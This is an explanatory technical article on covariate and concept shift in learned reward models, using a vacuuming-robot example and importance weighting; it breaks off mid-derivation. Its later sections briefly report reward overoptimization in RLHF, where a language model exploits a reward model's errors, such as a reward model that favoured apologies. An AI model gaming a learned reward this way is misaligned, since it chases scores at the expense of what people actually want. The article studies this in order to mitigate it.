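# Covariate Shift and Concept Shift in Learned Reward Functions

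## Learned rewards and the two ways conditions can change

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent meets or each action it takes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but few other tasks come with a ready-made one. Nobody has a formula for how tidy a room should be or how helpful an answer is. Designers therefore often collect human judgments, called labels, on a sample of cases and fit a function that predicts the judgment in cases no person has seen. This function is called a reward model, and it can score states, actions or responses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) laid out a research program based on learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it.

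Designers collect labels under particular circumstances, the labeled condition, and often go on to use the reward model in a new condition for which they have no labels. The model still outputs a score there, but the score can be misleading for two reasons. In covariate shift, the new condition presents a different mix of inputs, including some that were rare or absent among the labels, though the old labels are still correct for the inputs they cover. In concept shift, the designer values the same inputs differently in the new condition, so some of the old labels are wrong there.

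### How a reward model learns from labels

The simplest labels are scores. A person rates a floor, a robot's movement or a piece of text, and the designer fits the reward model by regression, adjusting its parameters to bring its outputs as close as possible to the ratings. If the designer minimizes squared error and has a flexible model and plenty of labels, the model's score for an input approaches the average rating people give it.

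Comparisons are easier for labelers to provide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts which of two short clips of an agent's behavior they preferred. They used these preferences to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Language model developers apply the same idea to text by having labelers mark the better of two responses to a prompt. In the usual reward model, described in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), a pretrained language model processes the prompt and one response as a single sequence, and a linear layer converts the model's internal representation at the last token into one number, the reward.

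A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects such numbers to choices. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write it for a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ as

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable, by minimizing the average of −log p over all labeled pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. A reward learned from comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and a designer who wants to know whether an action is worth taking at all has to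 include "do nothing" among the options that people compare.

With either kind of label, the data determine the function only near the inputs that people judged. Farther away, the score depends on regularities the model learned, some of which are accidental. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a reward model that learns to predict preference from response length. *GIFT* (2026), which concerns robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a learned reward may give "arbitrary or misleading values" to states the training data did not cover.

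### Why the labels cover only some conditions

Rewards are often hard to measure outside a prepared setting. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot's reward may depend on the positions of all the objects around it, and that a dialog system's reward may depend on whether the user is happy. An engineer can measure these in an instrumented laboratory or with a human supervisor present, but not continuously once the system is deployed. Cost is another obstacle, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, name medicine and finance as fields where correct answers are scarce or expensive to obtain.

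The resulting problem is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent acts in many settings and has to do well in all of them, but it sees its reward in only a few. Paul Christiano discussed this as a research direction in a 2016 essay, and Finn's group formalized it later that year. They start from a distribution over Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a task, each consisting of states, actions, rules for how actions change states, and a reward. They draw a labeled set from this distribution, where the agent can observe the reward, and an unlabeled set, where it can act but can't observe the reward. The goal is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward over the whole distribution. In their driving example, the labeled set is a range of closed courses and the unlabeled set is real highways and city streets.

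Finn and colleagues' definition assumes that the reward function is the same in every setting, so their problem includes covariate shift but excludes concept shift. Even so, a reward model fitted by regression to the available labels had mixed results in their simulations. They fitted it in easy settings, let the robot continue learning from its scores in harder ones, and measured success over a range that included both. They compared the result with a policy trained only in the settings with labeled rewards. For a cheetah-like robot jumping over walls, using the reward model raised success from 56% to 73%. For a two-jointed arm whose mass could be far greater than in the labeled settings, it lowered success from 75% to 60%, while training on the true reward gave 80%. On a third task, steering around an obstacle, success fell from 65% to 29%, but training on the true reward gave only 36%,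 so errors in the reward model cannot explain most of the failures.

This setting is now common in the training of language models. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model true rewards on 20% of its attempts at mathematics, coding and general questions and predicted rewards on the rest. The larger of their two main models reached 97.3% of its performance with full labeling. The labeled and unlabeled questions were random splits of the same datasets, so nothing had shifted. The method also came close to full labeling on three datasets it had not trained on. Those questions were new, but the reward still depended on whether the answer was correct, and correctness does not change between datasets as a person's wishes can.

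Random splits are the mildest case, because the labeled part then resembles the unlabeled part. Often, though, the designer chooses what to label. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies which states to label on a fixed budget to get the best final policy, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to the case where the designer keeps the labels and fits a reward model to them. A well-chosen set of labels may be more useful than a random set of the same size, but its mix of states will usually differ from the mix the agent meets, so the designer has deliberately created a covariate shift.

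Training an agent on the reward model also shifts the reward model's inputs. People label responses from one version of a system, and optimization then produces a version that gives different responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this the counterpart of covariate shift in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The shift can be severe, since the optimizer searches for high scores and will find regions where the score is high by mistake. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on the resulting error. The bound depends on the reward model's error on its training data and on a coefficient that grows as the optimized system's outputs move away from those data. It measures error against a single true reward, so like the definition by Finn's group, it does not cover a designer whose values differ between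 conditions.

### Two factors, two shifts

Let x stand for everything the reward model receives as input, and r for the label. With ratings, x might be a description of a floor and r a number. With comparisons, x is a prompt together with two responses, and r records which one the labeler chose. Each condition has a joint distribution p(x, r), which gives the probability of each input occurring together with each label, and probability theory splits it into two factors:

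$$p(x, r) = p(x)\, p(r \mid x)$$

The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(r | x) is how people label a given input. In covariate shift, p(x) differs between the labeled and the new condition while p(r | x) stays the same. In concept shift, p(r | x) differs. For a reward, that difference has to come from a difference in what the designer values. If the same person rates the same floor differently on two mornings out of inattention, the difference is label noise.

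The remedy depends on which factor has changed. If only p(x) has changed, a designer can often reuse the old labels with importance weights, which count each label according to how much more often its input occurs in the new condition. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, show that estimating these weights requires only unlabeled inputs from the new condition, whereas adapting to a change in p(r | x) requires labeled ones. In their example of concept shift, a medical prognosis is either remission or complications, and doctors later begin to count additional medical conditions as complications, so the correct labels change even though the patients are the same.

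Both factors can change at once, and for rewards they probably often do, because events that change what people want tend to change their circumstances too. Le and colleagues tested reward models across datasets that all target one broad quality, such as helpfulness, but may differ in prompts, response styles, instructions to labelers and the preferences behind the labels. They trained large reward models on labels from a smaller "teacher" model. One, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, beat its teacher by 0.33 points of accuracy on unseen HelpSteer3 comparisons and by 4.69 points on a second dataset, but fell 2.61 points behind it on a third, Anthropic's helpfulness data. We can't tell from these figures how much of the variation comes from unfamiliar prompts and how much from labelers who wanted something else.

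Papers define these terms differently. Kouw and Loog use "concept shift" only for cases where p(x) stays fixed. So do Lemberger and Panico in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), who add that it is often called "concept drift" when the change happens over time. The wider sense, any change in p(r | x) whether or not p(x) also changes, suits rewards better for the reason just given. It matches the definition of concept drift in *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting such changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, so a pure covariate shift also counts as concept drift. Even "real concept drift" has two meanings, a changed p(r | x) in *Frouros* and covariate shift in a footnote in Lemberger and Panico.

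More recent work often avoids the problem by naming the factor that changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses "X-shift" for covariate shift and "Y|X-shift" for concept shift, where Y is the label. "Conditional shift" is less clear because it doesn't specify which variable is conditional on which. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses a similar term, "conditional probability shift", in a narrow sense. It means that the label's distribution given a few selected features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given the label and the selected features stays the same.

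Label shift, or prior shift, splits the joint distribution into p(r) and p(x | r) instead, and assumes that the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, recommends this assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A rating of a floor's cleanliness does not cause the floor to be clean or dirty, so label shift is seldom the natural starting assumption for rewards. A change in the proportions of high and low ratings is also poor evidence of label shift, because a new mix of inputs can change those proportions too.

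### A robot that decides whether to vacuum

A household robot comes to a floor and either vacuums it or leaves it alone. Leaving it alone is always worth 0, which sets the zero point that comparisons alone do not fix. The robot's owner labeled floors during the day on weekdays, when most were only lightly dirty. The robot now also has to work after a party, and at night while someone is asleep.

| Condition | Lightly dirty floors | Heavily dirty floors | Value of vacuuming a lightly dirty floor | Value of vacuuming a heavily dirty floor | Shift from the labeled condition |
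|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday daytime (labeled) | 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 | none |
| After a party | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.0 | covariate shift |
| At night, someone asleep | 20% | 80% | −1.0 | −0.2 | covariate and concept shift |

After the party, heavily dirty floors rise from one fifth of the total to four fifths, and the owner wants them vacuumed as much as before. The labels provide less information about these floors than about lightly dirty ones, but that information is still accurate. At night the mix is the same as after the party, but the noise lowers the value of vacuuming either kind of floor by 1.2. The owner would still prefer to have a heavily dirty floor vacuumed over a lightly dirty one by 0.8, the same margin as during the day, so the change would show up in comparisons between vacuuming a floor and leaving it alone, but not in comparisons between two vacuumed floors.

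If the reward model's only input is the state of the floor, the sleeper is a hidden context variable, meaning a fact that affects what the owner values but that the model does not receive. The model then gives each kind of floor the same score at night as after the party, and nobody can tell the two conditions apart by inspecting the floors or the scores. Anyone who relies on such a model in a new condition without labels needs a reason to believe its scores there.

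## Stating what the reward depends on

The robot's owner wants the floors cleaned after a party but left alone at night, even though they look the same both times. Whether this is a concept shift depends on what the reward model receives as input. A designer therefore has to list the model's inputs and the hidden context variables before classifying any change.

### One change, two descriptions

Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* attributes changes in labels to facts missing from the input. "Mild weather", for example, means something different in Siberia and in Central Africa. In another example, a program that moved work between computers received only the lengths of various queues. Whether a computer was overloaded also depended on the kind of work it was doing, so the correct answer for the same queue lengths changed over time. Siththaranjan,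 Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) apply the idea to reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where examples of hidden context include the day of the week and the labeler's identity.

Let c stand for a context variable. Probability theory then gives

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_c p(r \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The term p(r | x, c) describes how people label input x in context c, and p(c | x) is how often that context accompanies x. If people label x differently in different contexts, a change in p(c | x) will usually change p(r | x), even when every p(r | x, c) stays fixed. Anyone who records only x and r will then conclude that values have changed, although people would still label each input in each context as before.

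Suppose the robot's owner had labeled floors at all hours, and someone was asleep for a fraction q of the labels on each kind of floor. The average value of vacuuming is then 0.2 − 1.2q for a lightly dirty floor and 1.0 − 1.2q for a heavily dirty one. At q = 10%, these averages are 0.08 and 0.88. If a new baby raises q to 50%, they fall to −0.4 and 0.4. Vacuuming a lightly dirty floor goes from slightly good to clearly bad on average, even though the owner has not changed their mind about anything.

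How a reward model averages over a hidden variable depends on the kind of label. A least-squares fit to numerical ratings approaches the average rating across contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives, regardless of how much better it is. If someone is asleep 30% of the time, the average value of vacuuming a lightly dirty floor is −0.16, so a model fitted to ratings would not vacuum. An owner who always picks the better option would still choose vacuuming in 70% of comparisons, so a model fitted to comparisons would vacuum. A hidden variable can therefore lead to the wrong decision even before any shift occurs.

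The robot's actual labels all come from weekday daytime, when nobody was asleep, so q was 0 in the labeled data, while at night it is 1. If the state of the floor is the model's only input, night is a concept shift. Now suppose the designer adds "someone is asleep" as an input. Vacuuming a lightly dirty floor next to a sleeper was always worth −1.0 to the owner, even on days when the situation never arose. The owner still values each full input the same way, and only the mix of inputs has changed. This is covariate shift by definition, but the problem is now missing overlap, because no label covers a case where someone is asleep.

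Adding the variable distinguishes night inputs from the labeled ones, so the designer knows which labels to collect. Until the designer collects them, the model's scores for night inputs remain arbitrary, because the variable had the same value in every labeled example and training could not determine its effect.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined in such cases. It averages the difference between the old and new labels for the same input. If an input had no chance of occurring in the labeled condition, probability theory does not determine what its old label would have been, so the average can take any value, and no amount of data from that condition can determine it. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input with nearby labeled ones and compare the labels within each pair. This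 measure is defined even when the inputs do not overlap, but estimating it requires labels from both conditions and a choice of which inputs count as near.

Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they compare treated and untreated patients. They have to assume that no unmeasured fact influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of being in either group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, point out that measuring more facts about each patient makes the first assumption more plausible but the second less plausible, because the added facts help predict who was treated. They also show that if every patient's chance of treatment is between 10% and 90%, no classifier can tell treated from untreated patients with more than 90% accuracy. The same reasoning applies when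 comparing a labeled condition with a new one. For the robot, knowing that someone is asleep identifies the condition with certainty, so the two conditions don't overlap.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes this trade-off for prediction in general. When an unobserved variable influences both inputs and outcomes, a change in its distribution can cause both covariate shift and concept shift. The paper proves, under assumptions about which variables cause which, that adding variables informative about the outcome reduces concept shift and increases covariate shift.

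*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* contrasts images, which people label consistently, with tabular data, where missing variables make changes in p(r | x) common. A reward model's inputs resemble tabular data when they omit who asked for the response or why.

### When the labels cover every context

Adding the variable can solve the problem if the labeled data include all of its values. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński et al., 2024) studies this for models that predict a disease Y from a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram. A patient characteristic V, such as age, affects both the disease and the measurement. The paper shows that if only the distribution of V changes, p(Y | X, V) stays the same but p(Y | X) generally does not.

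Their simulation makes the difference extreme. V has two values, and 80% of patients with V = 0 and 90% of those with V = 1 have the disease. Measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For V = 0, the mean is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and for V = 1, it is −3 for sick patients and 3 for healthy ones. A high reading therefore suggests disease if V = 0 and health if V = 1. For example, a reading of 2 implies a probability of disease above 99% if V = 0 and below 0.01% if V = 1. A predictor that lacks V must average these two probabilities. The correct average for this reading is 92% when 40% of patients have V = 1, as in the training distribution, and 47% when 90% do.

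Blaas and colleagues derived one predictor from p(Y | X) and another from p(Y | X, V), both under the training distribution. They then varied the share of patients with V = 1 and compared each predictor with an ideal version recalculated for the new mix. The predictor that used V matched its ideal version throughout, but the one without V fell behind its ideal version and did worse than random guessing once the share passed 80%.

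This success depends on training data with plenty of patients from both groups. If every training patient had come from the V = 0 group, the data would not have determined how to interpret a measurement from the other group, and the designer would face the same problem as the robot's designer at night.

An omitted variable also does little harm if knowing it would barely change the prediction. In a second simulated scenario, where this was the case, both predictors stayed close to their ideal versions. The group then ran tests on real electrocardiograms, raising the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age as an input improved the results only slightly, and not for every diagnosis.

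In a third scenario, V did not cause the disease but was only associated with it through some other factor, and the strength of that association changed. Neither predictor was reliable, and either could perform better. A clock would be this kind of variable for the robot. People usually sleep at night, but if the owner takes a night job, a robot that relies on the clock will vacuum during the day while the owner is sleeping. A sensor that detects sleeping people would still work after that change.

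### When context also determines the questions

In preference data for language models, the people who judge the responses often wrote the prompts too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyzes this as confounding, meaning that a user's context influences both what the user asks and which response the user prefers. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics that untrained users rarely ask about, receive responses full of jargon, and tend to like that level of detail.

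For a niche medical prompt, p(c | x) is concentrated on experts, so a reward model trained on the pooled data would learn that technical responses to such prompts are good. If patients later start asking the same questions, p(c | x) changes, and the model will probably overestimate how much they like jargon.

Assigning prompts to labelers at random makes the prompt independent of the labeler's group, so p(c | x) equals each group's overall share of the labelers, but the model still averages over the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If a school with many low-income students then adopts the chatbot, the mix of users changes,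 and the old labels favor the wrong responses for most of the new users.

A designer who records the user's context can estimate preferences separately for each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this requires overlap within groups, meaning that each group has some chance of judging every relevant kind of prompt and response. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to test what happens without this overlap. In the original data, labelers judged helpfulness on requests for assistance and harmlessness on prompts meant to elicit harmful behavior, so each criterion was applied to only one type of prompt. Siththaranjan's group had added synthetic labels that apply the other criterion to each type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to build six training sets, in which 50% to 100% of examples kept the original pairing of criterion and prompt type.

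All three of their reward models received the criterion as an input. When each type of prompt always came with the same criterion in training, the models did well on new examples with the same pairing. On examples with the opposite pairing, their accuracy was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of these opposite pairings. The models did poorly because the training data lacked labels for those pairings, even though the criterion was in their input.

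### Learning the wrong feature

A reward model can also fail in a new condition even when nobody's values depend on a hidden fact. If two features always occur together in the labeled data, a reward based on either one will fit the labels, and the model may learn the one people don't care about.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward relied on the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions when it should have used the distance between them. It gave even higher scores for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons and predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly,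 but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. On a second task, scratching an itch, the model's accuracy was 92.8%, but the robot succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, against 97% with the true reward. High accuracy on held-out labels from the labeled condition is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the right feature.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) isolated the problem with two cubes. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger cube, and a program labeled its attempts accordingly. During training, the larger cube always had the same color within a task, for example red for picking up and blue for placing. The test swapped the colors. This is covariate shift rather than concept shift, because the correct answer still depended only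 on size, but the inputs now combined size and color in ways that the labels for that task had never included.

They also gave some models a reason with each preference: "the cube is larger". Their method converts the reason into a vector and splits the model's representation of each attempt into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both attempts. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the preferred attempt received the higher reward. The last two columns are for models trained on two tasks with opposite colors.

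| Task and input | One task, training colors | One task, swapped colors | Two tasks, swapped colors | Two tasks with reasons, swapped colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, numerical state | 98.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| Placing, numerical state | 100.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Picking up, images | 83.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 70.7 |
| Pushing, images | 100.0 | 61.0 | 67.3 | 98.7 |

The 16.7% accuracy on picking up from images is far below the 50% that guessing would give, which is consistent with a model that mostly follows color. On picking up from numerical state, adding the reasons by a simpler method, without the split, barely helped (62%). The full method still reached 78.3% on that task with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. Variety in the labels also helped. With four training tasks, accuracy on picking up from numerical state was 70.7% without reasons and 77.3% with them.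 On pulling, the model without reasons did better, 90.7% to 86.0%. All of these results come from simulation, with machine-written reasons that were always correct. People's reasons will be noisier, so the gains from them will probably be smaller.

The two features don't have to be perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward that weighted a response's truthfulness at one quarter and how well it followed instructions at three quarters. They trained reward models on data in which the two scores had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset they drew from. The models were 67.8% accurate on new examples with the same correlation and 59.7% accurate on examples where the correlation was negative. With uncorrelated training scores, the corresponding figures were 69.3% and 64.5%.

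Audit labels from the new condition can reveal both wrong features and concept shift, but to tell them apart, the designer also has to ask how the person would have judged the same input in the labeled condition. Someone who picks the large blue cube now would also have picked it during training, so the model learned the wrong feature. The owner who objects to vacuuming a floor at midnight would have accepted it at noon, so the owner's judgment depends on something the model does not receive.

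### Listing the context variables

A designer can do the first part of this work on paper, starting with a list of the facts that might differ between the labeled and new conditions, whether or not the model receives them. For each fact, the designer asks whether they would label the same input differently if only that fact changed. Finally, the designer marks which of these facts were constant across the labeled data.

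Constant facts are easy to miss because nothing in the labels draws attention to them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a reward for a self-driving car, designed in clear weather, that omits slowing down on wet roads. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues explain how to interpret such an omission. They imagine an engineer who designs a robot's reward thinking of grass and dirt paths but not lava. Where there is no lava, a reward that ignores it and a reward that penalizes it produce the same behavior. The engineer's choice of the first is therefore no evidence that driving through lava is acceptable, and the value of lava should count as unknown.

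For the vacuuming robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Fact | Would the owner label the same floor differently? | In the weekday labels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is asleep | Yes | Constant: nobody was | Concept shift if the model lacks this input, missing overlap if it has it |
| Guests are about to arrive | Yes | Varied | The model needs this input, or a change in how often guests come will look like concept shift |
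| The room is dark | No | Constant: daylight | The owner's values hold, but a model that uses camera images may misjudge dark floors |
| The floor is in the kitchen | No | Varied, but the dirtiest floors were all in the kitchen | The model may have learned to reward vacuuming the kitchen |

No such list will be complete. Reddy and colleagues argue that no finite set of recorded variables can fully remove the ambiguity that hidden variables create. The answers in the second column are also the owner's predictions, which may be wrong if the owner has never heard the robot at two in the morning.

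## When only the states change: reweighting the old labels

After the party, the robot's weekday labels are still correct, but most of them describe lightly dirty floors, which are now rare. Importance weights can correct the fit for this change.

### Deriving the importance weight

Let the loss ℓ(x, r; θ) measure how badly a reward model with parameters θ predicts the label r for the input x. The designer would like to choose the θ that minimizes the average loss in the new condition:

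$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,r} p_{\text{new}}(x,r)\,\ell(x,r;\theta)$$

The available labels come from the labeled condition, whose distribution is p_old. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(x, r) turns the sum into an average over that condition:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,r} p_{\text{old}}(x,r)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,r)}{p_{\text{old}}(x,r)}\,\ell(x,r;\theta)$$

The fraction still depends on how people would label inputs in the new condition, which nobody has observed. Splitting both joint distributions into their factors removes that dependence:

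$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,r)}{p_{\text{old}}(x,r)} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(r\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(r\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} = w(x)$$

The factor p(r | x) cancels at the second equals sign. This step requires people to label each input the same way in both conditions, so it fails when values change. What remains is the importance weight w(x), which depends only on how often inputs occur. The designer then minimizes the weighted average of the loss over the n old labels,

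$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,r_i;\theta)$$

and the expected value of this average is exactly the loss in the new condition.

The derivation also divides by p_old(x), so it requires overlap. An input that had no chance of being labeled contributes nothing to the weighted average, however common it is in the new condition.

With only a few kinds of input, the designer can estimate the weights by counting. For images or text, a common approach is to train a classifier on unlabeled inputs to predict which condition each one came from. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of inputs from both conditions and gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the new condition, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

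### One score for every floor

Suppose the robot's reward model gives vacuuming a single score, whatever the floor looks like. A least-squares fit to the weekday labels sets this score to their average, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36.

After the party, lightly dirty floors fall from 80% to 20% of the total, so their labels get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Heavily dirty floors rise from 20% to 80%, so theirs get a weight of 4. The weighted fit is

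$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 1.0 = 0.84$$

The score of 0.84 is the correct average value of vacuuming after the party, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.0. Both this score and the uncorrected 0.36 are above 0, so the robot would vacuum with either one. The correction matters if the robot could instead load the dishwasher, which the owner values at 0.5. With a score of 0.36 for vacuuming, the robot would load the dishwasher, and with 0.84 it would vacuum.

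Weighting makes the fit less precise. Out of 1,000 labels, the 200 for heavily dirty floors now carry 80% of the total weight, so noise in those 200 has a large effect. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250} \approx 308$$

If labels are equally noisy for both kinds of floor, the standard error of the fitted score is 1.8 times what it would be with 1,000 equally weighted labels.

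The average squared weight is 1,000/308, or 3.25. It equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds which imply that weighted averages are accurate when the sample is much larger than this number, so the party, with a sample of 1,000, is an easy case.

A designer can also apply only part of the correction by raising every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. For the robot, after rescaling the weights so that they average 1 over the labels, this gives:

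| Exponent η | Weight, lightly dirty | Weight, heavily dirty | Fitted score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 640 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.84 | 308 |

A smaller exponent leaves more of the original bias but makes better use of the labels. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that full weighting can be unstable in finite samples. A designer rarely knows everything that determines the best exponent: how severe the shift is, how extreme the largest weights are, how accurate the weight estimates are, how noisy the labels are, and how far the model is from the truth.

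### When the weights change nothing

A reward model could instead have a separate score for each kind of floor. All lightly dirty floors have the same weight, so the weighted average of their labels is still 0.2. The average for heavily dirty floors likewise stays at 1.0. This model therefore scores floors correctly after the party even without weights.

The crude model needed weights because no single score is right for both kinds of floor, so the best compromise depends on the mix. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters reproduces the true p(r | x). *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that as the sample grows, full importance weights are optimal for a misspecified model and equal weights for a correctly specified one. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two,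 and Shimodaira selects them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the second half of this result to finite samples. They proved for a broad class of correctly specified models that no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. Their result holds even if the importance weights have no upper limit. The error in the new condition is roughly proportional to

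$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(I_{\text{new}}\,I_{\text{old}}^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where each matrix I, the Fisher information, describes how much a typical label from that condition reveals about the parameters. For the robot with two separate scores and equally noisy labels, the trace is 0.2/0.8 + 0.8/0.2 = 4.25. It would be 2 if the mix had not changed. The 1,000 weekday labels are therefore worth about 470 labels collected after the party. Weights can't recover this loss, but more labels for heavily dirty floors can.

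For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues found that weighting is the best possible method in certain worst cases if the weights are bounded. They argue that the correctly specified case is becoming more relevant because large modern models can approximate almost any true relationship. But a model that can represent the right function may not learn it from a limited set of labels, as the robot arm that followed color instead of size showed.

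Flexible models create another difficulty for weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades with further training if the network can separate the training data. The same can happen to a reward model trained on comparisons. Once it ranks every labeled pair correctly, it can reduce the loss on all pairs at once by widening the gaps between scores, so the weights no longer force it to favor some pairs over others. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier demonstrations of this failure all used losses with exponential tails, a class that includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

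Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. They found these fixes unsatisfying because a designer has no principled way to decide how much regularization produces the intended weighting. A reward model trained briefly on labels that contradict each other may never reach this stage, so the weights could still matter.

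Weights can also do harm when they correct for a difference that has nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the party also means that more of the floors are in the dining room, but the owner doesn't care which room a floor is in. Weighting by room then reduces the effective sample size without correcting any bias. The analysis in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds that ignoring a relevant shift causes bias and that weighting for an irrelevant one adds error. The paper computes weights from a learned summary of the input, meant to keep only what predicts the label.

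### Language models drift away from the labeled responses

Training a language model with a reward model produces a covariate shift even if the users and prompts stay the same. The labeled responses usually come from a language model fine-tuned only on example answers. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly, until the language model writes responses unlike any that people compared.

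Some of those responses score well by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training on such a model raises the score while the quality of the responses stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that overoptimization is especially acute when the reward model has few labels or when the language model has moved far from the responses that people labeled. Developers usually limit this movement with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the language model's distribution over responses differs from the original one.

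Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimization as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly. The parameters that fit best on the original language model's responses are then generally not the best for a later version's responses, even with unlimited labels.

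Let s be a prompt, π₁ the original language model and πᵢ the current one. The importance weight for a labeled pair is

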